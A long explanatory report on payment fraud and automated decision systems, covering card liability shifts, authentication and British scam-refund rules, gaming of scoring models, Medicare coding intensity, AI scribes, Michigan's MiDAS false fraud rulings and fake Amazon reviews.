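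American online fraud has since grown. On single-message networks, the fraud rate rose by more than 10 basis points between 2021 and 2023 and overtook the rate on dual-message networks. This rise came far too late to be a reaction to the 2015 shift, and single-message networks carried only 5% of online debit spending in 2023. They were fairly new to online shopping, and a 2022 rule change stopped banks from excluding them from it, so they may have been less prepared.

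### Who bears the losses

The liability shift changed who paid for fraud on dual-message networks, though it had little effect on counterfeiting there. In 2021, in-store fraud on these networks cost merchants 7.9 basis points of spending and the issuing banks 4.3. Before the shift, merchants had paid less than the banks. Because the banks' share of the losses fell even as the fraud rate rose, a bank that looked only at its own losses could have judged chips a success.

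American merchants usually pay for online fraud unless the buyer has passed a 3-D Secure check, in which case the bank pays. Few American merchants use the check. Banks' online losses on dual-message networks stayed at around 4 basis points from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' losses rose from 10.0 to 13.4, with a peak of 15.0 in 2019. On single-message networks, merchants' online losses more than doubled, from 5.4 basis points in 2021 to 12.8 in 2023.

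Cardholders still lose the least, but their losses are rising on both kinds of network, in shops and online. In shops on dual-message networks, their losses reached 2.5 basis points in 2021 and rose by another 0.8 by 2023, even as merchants' and banks' losses fell. Consumer protection rules did not change between 2011 and 2021. Under federal rules, a customer who reports a lost card within two business days loses at most $50, but there is no limit on what a customer can lose after failing to report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement. Hayashi suggests that customers may be reporting later or that banks may have become stricter about refunds, but says the cause is unknown.

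### Checking the person instead of the card

Online shops cannot read a card's chip, so the remaining option is to check the buyer. Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone that receives a one-time passcode; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

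The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank report that payments with this check generally had less fraud than payments without it, especially card payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require the check and shops often do not use it. That ratio probably overstates the check's effect, because payments to shops outside the EEA differ from payments within it in other ways, and criminals may choose shops abroad because they skip the check. The benefit was less clear for transfers between bank accounts.

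Total payment fraud in the EEA still rose, from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The EBA calls the fraud rate stable, at around 0.002% of the value of all payments. That rounding can hide a large change, since 0.0018% and 0.0022% both round to 0.002%. Losses on cards issued in the EEA grew by 29% to €1.329 billion. According to the EBA, criminals now often target payments exempt from the check, or manipulate the real customer into passing it.

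In Britain, criminals persuade people to read out their one-time passcodes, then use them to make a purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases of card-not-present fraud in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2016. But the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, which UK Finance credits to the passcodes. Total card-not-present losses were almost the same, at £432.3 million in 2016 and £423.5 million in 2025, although card spending had grown. Losses from all card fraud fell from 8.4 to 5.7 basis points of spending. The online checks held losses down, but many more people had to cancel a card and argue with their bank.

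### When the victim makes the payment

A criminal who can talk someone into reading out a passcode can also talk them into sending money. In Britain, tricking someone into sending money is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The customer logs in on their own phone, passes every check and makes a transfer to an account the criminal controls. Technically this is an ordinary payment, and it looks like one to the bank.

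British losses to these scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to UK Finance. Losses to unauthorised fraud, in which someone else makes the payment, fell 5%, to £703.4 million. The gap narrowed further in the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised fraud rose 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, while unauthorised fraud fell 2%, to £343.5 million.

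Between 2020 and 2025, unauthorised losses fell by £80 million and authorised losses rose by £156 million. These changes do not establish that criminals switched from one kind of fraud to the other. Both kinds of loss fell between 2021 and 2023, when authorised losses dropped from £583.2 million to £459.7 million. We also cannot tell from the totals whether the same people commit both kinds of fraud.

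The evidence is better for a shift within authorised fraud. In redirection scams, the victim means to pay a real business or person, but a criminal diverts the money, for instance by posing as a solicitor with new account details for a house deposit. British banks now offer a check called Confirmation of Payee, which tells customers whether the name they typed matches the name on the account. Redirection scams' share of authorised losses fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

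In other scams, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, who then never delivers. These include fake investments, goods that do not exist, and online romances that end in requests for money. A name check does not help because the name is correct. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Sellers of non-existent phones or holiday rentals accounted for 71% of all authorised fraud cases, with an average loss of £671. Investment scams were far less common but cost victims almost £15,000 on average.

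Chips, passcodes and name checks establish that the card is real, that the customer is who they claim to be and that the money reaches the named account. But a buyer who pays in advance still cannot check whether the seller will deliver, which is the same problem as in the trust-poor market.

### Should banks refund the victims?

Since 7 October 2024 British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams. Phoebe Seers of Reuters noted in June 2026 that no other country requires this. The rule covers transfers between British accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half. The victim's bank may keep back up to £100, and it may refuse claims from customers who did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability affected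 their ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes over the quality of goods.

Before that, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed it refunded 68% of what their customers lost, and firms that had not signed refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

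Published figures for the share of losses refunded since the rule began range from 61% to 97%, depending on which losses they include. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money, or £316 million, on claims that qualified in the 18 months to March 2026. In its comments on the evaluation, the PSR gives 97% for claims within the scope of the rule. Frontier Economics counts all scam losses on Faster Payments, the main British transfer system, whether or not the claim qualified, and finds that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. UK Finance's figures, which also include payments abroad and by larger businesses, work out at 61% for 2025. The lower figures are a better guide for victims who do not yet know whether their claims qualify.

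#### Did the rule reduce scams?

Frontier Economics estimates that scams over Faster Payments fell by 21% after the rule began, compared with 2023, a reduction worth £73 million a year. UK Finance reports a 19% rise for 2025, but it records a scam when the bank closes the claim. Frontier Economics records it when the victim made the payment, and counts only scams reported within six months. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule did.

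This explanation is reasonable, but the next year or so will test it. Investment scams reported 18 months late in the first half of 2026 took place in the second half of 2024, around the time the rule started. If the rule also reduced investment scams, the losses in UK Finance's figures, which have risen so far, should begin to fall soon.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group and instead looked at whether the firms with the most to lose changed the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with unusually high fraud in one year often have less the next year anyway, so part of this pattern would have appeared without the rule. Still, the size of the falls and the firms' own accounts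 of why they tightened their controls suggest that the rule had an effect.

Some of the fraud probably moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on scam payments abroad were roughly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. If the rule caused all of this £39 million rise, it offset about half of the £73 million gain, a larger share than the third that van Ours and Vollaard found for immobilisers. The comparison is rough because scam payments abroad are counted by when they were reported, not when they happened. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since the spring of 2023, well before the rule. The consumer group Which? also reports a sharp increase in scams using transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule does not cover either.

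Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year, excluding refunds. Subtracting this from savings of £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracting the £39 million abroad gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is positive because scams would probably have grown without the rule, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

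#### The arguments

The main argument for making banks pay for fraud is that they can reduce it and will do more if it costs them money. This applies above all to the receiving bank, which holds the account where the criminal collects the money but generally paid nothing towards victims' losses before the rule. The firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest, so the worst could improve a lot. The liability shift for chip terminals used the same logic and got terminals into shops. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, so banks there have less to gain from preventing them.

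It also seems unfair that a customer deceived by a professional criminal should be so much worse off than one whose passcode the same criminal stole. Banks already have to refund customers when someone else uses their account.

There is little evidence so far for critics' worry that customers who expect a refund will be less careful or will invent scams. Banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and false claims accounted for 0.5% of claims by value. Banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness and false claims are both hard to prove, and a few suspect that false claims have increased. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, and the rest could not have become careless because of it, so later evidence will be a fairer test once more people know.

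Costs also fall unevenly across firms. Refunds rose by 2.6% of revenue at one firm, but at most firms they fell or rose by less than 0.5%. Larger firms said the costs were manageable but left them less to invest in products and services. The costs can take up a larger share of revenue at smaller firms. Some firms might stop serving customers they consider risky, which would harm honest people.

Banks object that the rule makes them pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. UK Finance reports that 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text message, and argues that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost. UK Finance represents the banks, so it has an interest in this argument, but Which? also accuses the technology companies of letting fraudsters run rampant. Online scams tend to be small, but they account for 32% of losses, while calls and texts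 account for 28% and the origin of another 24% is unknown. These figures rely on what victims report, and victims do not always know where a scam began.

Refunding a victim moves the loss to the bank without recovering the stolen money, so the refund rule reduces fraud only by making banks more careful beforehand. Banks can help by, for example, holding suspicious payments or closing accounts that collect scam money, but only a platform can remove a fake advertisement before anybody sees it. The case for making platforms pay therefore does not depend on banks being blameless, since both could reduce the fraud but only banks currently have to pay when it succeeds.

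UK Finance also wants the law to require online marketplaces to verify their sellers and protect payments. This would add a check on the seller, which chips, passcodes and name checks do not provide. Many marketplaces already offer secure payment, but criminals get around it by persuading buyers to pay by bank transfer instead.

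## How do people game an automated score, and what does it cost to stop them?

Chips and passcodes check whether a card or a customer is genuine, but many other automated decisions depend on a score that estimates, for example, how likely a borrower is to repay or how ill a patient is. People who want a better result can change the data behind the score. The operator can make this less rewarding, but the usual methods discard useful information or burden people who never cheated.

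### Why a good predictor stops working

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) imagines a school that therefore chooses its pupils by the number of books in their homes. Books are fairly cheap, so parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books predicts school performance well only while parents have no reason to buy books for show. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

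A model trained on past data has the same weakness. Its developers look for patterns among people who did not know their behaviour would matter, then apply those patterns to people who do know. A lender might find that customers who make many phone calls repay more often. Once borrowers learn this, some will make calls just to get a loan, and the number of calls will predict repayment less well.

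Governments have the same problem with welfare rules. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on a Colombian programme whose eligibility formula became known to local officials. Manipulation then reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. But some people respond to a score by improving what it is meant to measure, like a pupil who learns more by studying hard for an exam.

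Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game with two moves. The operator first publishes a rule *f*, which in a simplified version gives 1 to the people it accepts and 0 to everyone else. A person with true features *x* then presents the features *x′* that maximise

*b* · *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *b* is the benefit of being accepted, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of changing *x* into *x′*. Someone who already qualifies changes nothing. Anyone else fakes just enough to pass if that costs less than *b*, and otherwise also changes nothing. The operator wants a rule that still accepts the right people after everyone has responded to it.

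Suppose the pass mark is 70, a pass is worth 100 and faking a point costs 20. Someone with a true score of 67 pays 60 to gain 100. At 65, faking costs as much as a pass is worth, and below 65 it costs more. If people who break even also fake, everyone with a true score of 65 or more passes.

The operator can correct for this by raising the mark to 75. Now only people with a true score of at least 70 find it worthwhile to reach the mark, which restores the true standard of 70. But people with true scores between 70 and 75, who deserve to pass, now have to fake a higher score.

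| True score | Deserves to pass | Result with the mark at 70 | Result with the mark at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65 | no | fails | fails |
| 65 to 69 | no | passes by faking | fails |
| 70 to 74 | yes | passes | passes only by faking |
| 75 or more | yes | passes | passes |

Suppose ten people have each whole-number score. Under the old mark, the 50 undeserving people who score 65 to 69 spend a total of 3,000 on faking to pass. Raising the mark keeps them out, but the 50 deserving people who score 70 to 74 now have to spend 3,000 on faking instead. If one in five of them refuses, the operator rejects ten deserving people and will probably never find out, because their scores look like those of anyone else who fell short.

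Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost that falls on deserving people the social burden. They show that an institution increases this burden when it protects itself better against gaming. An operator that counts only its own mistakes will not notice the increase.

The example also assumes that everyone fakes equally well. If some applicants have a clever friend to help them and pay only 10 per point, they can pass a mark of 75 with a true score of 66, while an honest applicant with 74 fails. No pass mark can correct this, because the presented score reflects skill at faking as well as merit.

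The cost of faking can also change as people learn. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) criticise earlier work for treating this cost as fixed, and propose a method that accounts for how current decisions affect future costs. If the cost in the example falls from 20 to 10 for everybody, the operator has to raise the mark to 80 to keep the true standard at 70, and deserving people have to fake up to ten points instead of five.

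### Secrecy and retraining

Many operators keep their scoring rule secret and retrain the model from time to time. Secrecy helps, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Secrecy also conflicts with laws that entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions, such as the European Union's data protection rules.

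Retraining has a different weakness, because each new model is fitted to the way people gamed the last one. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule based on three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to fake. Faking was ten times easier for half of the people. An ordinary model had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The retrained model ignored the easily faked behaviour, which cut the error to about 1,500. People then stopped faking that behaviour, so it looked informative again, the next model relied on it, and the error went back to about 4,200. The rules were still oscillating after a thousand rounds.

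A model that anticipated the faking had an error of about 7, both on the training data and in use. A developer who compared the two models only on past data would have chosen the ordinary one. The researchers picked these settings to show how much damage faking can do, so we can't infer much about real systems from the size of the gap.

### An experiment with phones in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether such a rule works with real people in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow from apps that base loan decisions on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations barred the researchers from lending, so they built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way and paid rewards based on it. A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent at the time.

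Each participant received 100 shillings a week for uploading data, plus whatever they earned from a weekly challenge. In some weeks there was nothing to do, which gave the researchers a record of normal behaviour. In others, the app paid for a single behaviour (for example, 12 shillings for every incoming call) to measure how easily people changed it. In the last part of the study, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The minimum payment under the formula was 50 shillings, and the maximum had been 250 until October 2019 (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*).

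In these last challenges, the researchers randomly varied the scoring rule and how much participants knew about it. Some participants faced a standard rule, fitted to normal behaviour, and others faced a robust rule that accounted for faking. Some knew only what the app was meant to predict, while others saw the formula in plain words and sliders showing how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

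#### How the robust rule works

The robust rule gives less weight to behaviour that some people can fake much more easily than others can. Suppose the score adds *β* for each unit of a behaviour, and that changing the behaviour from *x* to *x′* costs (*c*/2)(*x′* − *x*)², so each further step costs more than the last. The person then does best at *x′* = *x* + *β*/*c*, which raises the score by *β*²/*c*.

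If everyone had the same *c*, faking would add the same amount to every score and the operator could subtract it. The harm comes from differences in *c*. With a weight of 2, someone with a *c* of 1 gains 4 points from faking, and a more skilled faker with a *c* of 0.25 gains 16, a 12-point advantage. With a weight of 1, they gain 1 and 4 points, and the advantage falls to 3. Halving the weight halves the useful information from the behaviour but cuts the distortion to a quarter. Dropping the behaviour from the score would remove both.

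In the experiment, texts were easy to fake. An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts, while an extra cent per person called during the working day led them to call about 0.5 more people. Both estimates are imprecise. The standard rule for guessing income added 0.63 cents per call, subtracted 0.40 per text sent, and added 0.07 per text received. The robust rule lowered the amount added per call to 0.54, cut the deduction per text sent to 0.11, ignored texts received, and subtracted 0.12 for texts sent or received in the evening.

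#### What happened

The researchers measured how far each payment was from what the person should have received given their actual income, intelligence or other characteristic.

| Typical error in payments, all challenges together | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula made its errors 23% larger. Publishing the robust rule instead led to errors only 9% larger than those of the secret standard rule. When each formula was public, the robust rule's errors were 11% smaller than the standard rule's. This difference was statistically significant, but not for the income challenge alone.

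The two rules performed almost equally well when participants did not have the formula, mainly because they did not know what to fake. Most of the average changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction. This is a good case for secrecy over the months the study lasted, but a lender that uses the same rule for years gives fraudsters much longer to work it out.

The study is good evidence that an operator can plan for gaming, but weak evidence that phone data make a good score. Ordinary phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment, which was $3.96 under the published standard rule. The rewards were also small, and people would probably put more effort into faking for a large loan.

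Measuring the cost of faking also takes time and money. The researchers tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but simulations suggested that even these rough guesses could improve a rule for predicting income. They made little difference for intelligence.

### Diagnoses that raise a payment

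Far more money depends on a score used in American health insurance. Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, traditionally pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In 2025, 55% of eligible members had instead chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member. If the sum were the same for everyone, insurers would profit by avoiding ill people, so the government adjusts it with a risk score that rises with the member's recorded diagnoses. This gives insurers a reason to accept ill people, but also to record as many diagnoses as they can.

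The latest official estimates are in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual review by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It puts payments to these insurers at $615 billion in 2026, $76 billion (14%) more than the same members would cost in traditional Medicare. About $22 billion of the excess comes from coding intensity: insurers record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare would for the same people. Most of the rest arises because people who join tend to need less care than their scores predict, even before the insurer does anything.

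#### Correcting the score

The government corrects for extra coding by cutting every risk score by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. MedPAC estimates that without the cut, scores would be about 10% too high in 2026. The cut lowers a score of 1.10 to 1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035, which is why MedPAC still finds an excess of about 4%.

This cut has the same drawback as raising the pass mark, because it leaves careful insurers at a disadvantage. An insurer that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does gets a score of 0.94 for a member who should have 1.00, while one that codes 20% more gets 1.13. In 2024, eight insurers coded more than 20% above the traditional level, and 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was below the government's cut. Heavy coders can also use the extra money to offer better benefits and attract more members.

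Changing the formula worked better. Between 2024 and 2026 the government phased in a new way of turning diagnoses into scores, which MedPAC estimates lowered coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points each year. The overall excess fell from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2026. Insurers responded by offering to provide the standard benefits for less, and the rebates that pay for members' extra benefits still reached a record. CRFB's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade*, from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that excess coding will cost about $470 billion through 2035, 34% less than the group's previous estimate.

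The industry disputes these figures. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the lobby group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the government's Medicare agency that puts coding intensity at 1.5% to 2%. If that is what remains after the 5.9% cut, the excess would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion instead of $22 billion. If it is the figure before the cut, the government is taking back too much. The industry has an interest in a low number, and the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* describes an advocacy campaign to discredit MedPAC's findings. But the lower estimate comes from agency leaders, so the size of the problem is less certain than MedPAC's figures suggest.

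#### Fraud or better records?

An insurer commits fraud if it reports diabetes in a healthy member, but not if it finds and reports real diabetes that a doctor never wrote down. MedPAC says that both kinds of reporting raise risk scores and that the available data often make it impossible to tell them apart.

Even honest recording can lead to overpayment. Suppose 20 people have a disease, but doctors in traditional Medicare record only the ten worst cases, which cost an extra $5,000 each. The government therefore sets the payment for this diagnosis at $5,000. If an insurer then records all 20 cases correctly, it receives $100,000. The ten mild cases cost only $1,000 each, so care for all 20 costs $60,000.

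Stopping invented diagnoses takes audits and prosecution, and prosecutors have to prove each case. The government can respond to fuller recording by introducing a new formula, without having to prove that anyone lied.

### Do AI scribes raise the bill?

The same question arises about AI scribes, which listen to doctor-patient conversations and draft the medical notes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a brief from Congress's audit office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. It also describes a study in which scribes cut the time spent on notes by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026) reports that a study of five academic health centres also found time savings, and that health economists are concerned about higher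 bills.

A hospital's billing staff use the notes to choose billing codes, as TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* explains. A more complex visit pays more, and a scribe that records every problem mentioned in the conversation makes the higher code easier to justify.

Billing intensity has risen at hospitals and clinics that use AI scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that, at six health systems, the share of visits billed as high intensity rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. But the data run from 2018 to 2024, and scribes were rare for much of that time. The rules for billing office visits also changed in 2021, so scribes can explain at most part of the rise. Trilliant's research chief said in Healthcare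 Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the rise may reflect more accurate notes rather than deliberate overbilling.

In a study at the University of California, San Francisco, doctors who used an AI scribe saw 0.80 more patients a week than those who did not, or 2.8% more, and billed for more work. Insurers rejected their claims no more often. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* puts the gain at $3,044 per doctor per year. That is modest, but the study covered only office visits, and hospital stays pay more. The doctors had volunteered to use the scribe and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says it is unclear how much of the gain comes from extra care and how much from coding.

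The rejection rate may be unchanged because the bills were correct, or because insurers' checks look for missing paperwork, which a scribe is very good at supplying. An auditor could learn more by comparing the notes with a recording of the visit. That would show whether the doctor dealt with each condition on the bill, but not whether the patient needed the care.

HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, from a trade site, reports that some insurers have begun to push back by downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the doctor billed. It also cites an analysis of hospital claims by Blue Health Intelligence, which belongs to an association of insurers. Spending on hospital stays per member rose by 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the analysis attributes 1.8 percentage points of this, about a fifth, to coding. The growth in complex cases was concentrated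 in 10% of hospitals, which suggests that some hospitals changed their billing much more than others.

There is little evidence yet on how far insurers use their own AI to choose which claims to cut. Automatic downcoding, however simple the software, raises the standard a claim must meet to be paid in full. A doctor who treats a very ill patient and writes short notes by hand loses money, while one with a scribe has pages of detail to support an appeal. Downcoding therefore gives doctors without a scribe a reason to buy one, which would raise billed severity further.

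### When the score accuses honest people

A rejected loan applicant loses the loan, and a doctor whose claim an insurer cuts loses part of a fee. A false positive in a government fraud system can do far more harm, because the government also punishes the people it accuses.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could rule that they had committed fraud. Some people had stopped claiming long before and never saw the questions. The software also sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, so the person appeared to have earned money in weeks when they had no work. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits,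 on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed the fraud rulings made up to August 2015. The software had decided 40,195 cases on its own, and 85% of these rulings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those rulings were wrong. In total, about 44,000 accusations were false. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but a process that gets nearly half of its accusations wrong needs better evidence as well as staff approval. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

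An agency can end up with too many false positives even if its software works as intended, because other people bear most of the cost. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and each fraud costs the agency $1,000. A cautious setting catches 140 frauds and accuses 98 honest people, while a strict one catches 180 and accuses 490. The strict setting saves the agency another $40,000, but if each false accusation costs the accused person $300 in lost pay and legal help, the 392 extra accusations cost honest people $117,600. An agency that had to compensate them for these losses would choose the cautious setting.

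## Has automated filtering reduced fake reviews?

Sellers can raise a product's star rating without improving the product by paying for reviews. Online platforms use software to find and delete these reviews. The best evidence, from Amazon, shows that the software catches many of them, but usually too late to stop the seller from profiting. Platforms also check whether a reviewer bought the product. This makes fake reviews more expensive, but paid reviewers now buy the product and get a refund. Outside researchers still find signs of paid campaigns behind about one in eight five-star reviews from confirmed buyers.

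### Why a fake review is worth buying

Online shoppers have never met the seller and rarely know anyone who has, so they rely on strangers' reviews. Higher ratings and more reviews probably also move a product up the search results. A fake review can therefore persuade shoppers who look at the product and also show it to more of them.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed the trade in fake reviews directly, whereas earlier researchers mostly had to infer which reviews were fake. Between October 2019 and June 2020, their research assistants followed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. They found about 1,500 of the sellers' products on Amazon and tracked their ratings, prices and sales. Usually, the reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the full price back through PayPal. Sellers also paid a commission,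 averaging $6.24, for about 15% of the products. On a typical day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

A seller's main cost in getting a fake review is the product given away. Sherry He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25, one of which costs $15 to make and the other $20. Giving away the first costs the seller $15 plus about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission. An ordinary sale earns a profit of $8 after commission, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. For the second product, the review costs $24.40 and a sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At the same price, the seller of the product that costs less to make has more reason to buy fake reviews.

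Some economists have argued that fake reviews may do little harm if mainly sellers of good products buy them, for example for new products that nobody has reviewed yet, because the reviews then work much like advertising. But few of the products in the Facebook groups were new. Only 17 were in their first week on Amazon when their sellers sought reviews, and the typical product was five months old. The average rating was 4.4 stars, although earlier campaigns may have inflated it.

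### What the reviews did for sales

After a seller began recruiting fake reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. Their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but sellers tended to advertise more and cut prices at the same time, so it is unclear how much of this increase came from the reviews.

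He and colleagues studied a short period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting fake reviewers around then, and their products gained almost no reviews. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had started at other times. On Amazon's sales rank, where the best seller is number 1, the rank number of the 74 products rose by about 22%, meaning that they sold worse, while that of the others fell by about 16%. Prices and advertising changed in similar ways in both groups.

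Seventy-four products is a small group for this comparison, and the purge came just as the pandemic was changing what people bought. The researchers adjusted for weekly changes that affected all products. They also repeated the test as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, and the difference disappeared both times.

Sales fell again once the sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon's Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?*, one-star reviews rose from about 8.5% of all reviews to more than 13% over the next seven weeks. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, the share passed 20%. These reviews often complained of wasted money and products that broke or stopped working. If sellers had been buying reviews to get good new products noticed, the ratings should have stayed high. Some buyers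 may have given one star only to correct an average they thought was too high, but they too had bought something worse than its rating suggested.

### Why the delay matters

Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of the reviews on these products. The deletions seem well targeted, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings, longer texts and more photos than the ones that stayed, although length and photos normally make a review look more trustworthy. But Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, with a median of 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days.

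In the $25 example, a fake review costs $19.40 and each extra sale earns $8. Suppose the review brings in one extra sale every two weeks. If Amazon deletes it after two weeks, the seller has earned $8, for a net loss of $11.40. If Amazon deletes it after 53 days, the seller has earned about $30, for a net profit of about $11. Both filters are equally accurate and delete the same number of reviews, but only the faster one makes the fraud unprofitable.

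Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated that most products that bought fake reviews would recover the cost of a review within a few quarters if it stayed up. Amazon's average delay before deleting a review is shorter than that, so deletion may already make many of the reviews it catches unprofitable. Sellers may keep buying because about half of the reviews survive.

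Sellers may also keep buying fake reviews because deletion leaves them with part of the benefit. Products rose in the search results during a campaign and had barely slipped two months after it ended, even though Amazon was deleting reviews in the meantime. He et al. saw no sign that Amazon lowered these products in the search results, and few signs that it removed products or banned sellers. They suggest moving a product down the results when Amazon deletes its fake reviews, which could make the fraud unprofitable. These observations date from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon may have become faster or stricter since.

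### Does it help to require a purchase?

In the best-known comparison of open and customer-only review sites, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) studied hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. They reasoned that independent hotels with a single-unit owner had the most to gain from fake reviews. According to He and colleagues, these hotels' reviews differed between the two sites in a way that fits manipulation.

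Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive, especially negative reviews of competitors' products. A seller who buys a rival's product to give it one star pays the full price, and the rival's lost sales also benefit every other competitor. This is probably why fake negative reviews are rare on Amazon.

Amazon's "verified purchase" check does not stop someone who buys the product and takes a refund. On the products that recruited through Facebook, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it left up. The label is therefore almost no help in identifying honest reviews on these products, though it may be more useful across the whole site. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, looked for coordinated recruiting in a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023. They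 found strong evidence of it surrounding one in eight five-star reviews with the label, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. If both estimates are right, the share must be much higher among five-star reviews without the label.

### From wording to reviewer networks

Early filters relied mainly on a review's text, such as its similarity to other reviews. Paid reviewers have a reason to evade such filters, because sellers pay them only if the review appears. The economist Brett Hollenbeck, who worked on the Facebook study, told Nautilus in *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that many models trained to detect fake text therefore do not work well.

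The British Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) trained a model on known fakes from Facebook groups and applied it to 2.1 million reviews on nine shopping sites. It estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake. Whether a product shared reviewers with other products predicted fakes better than anything in the reviews' text.

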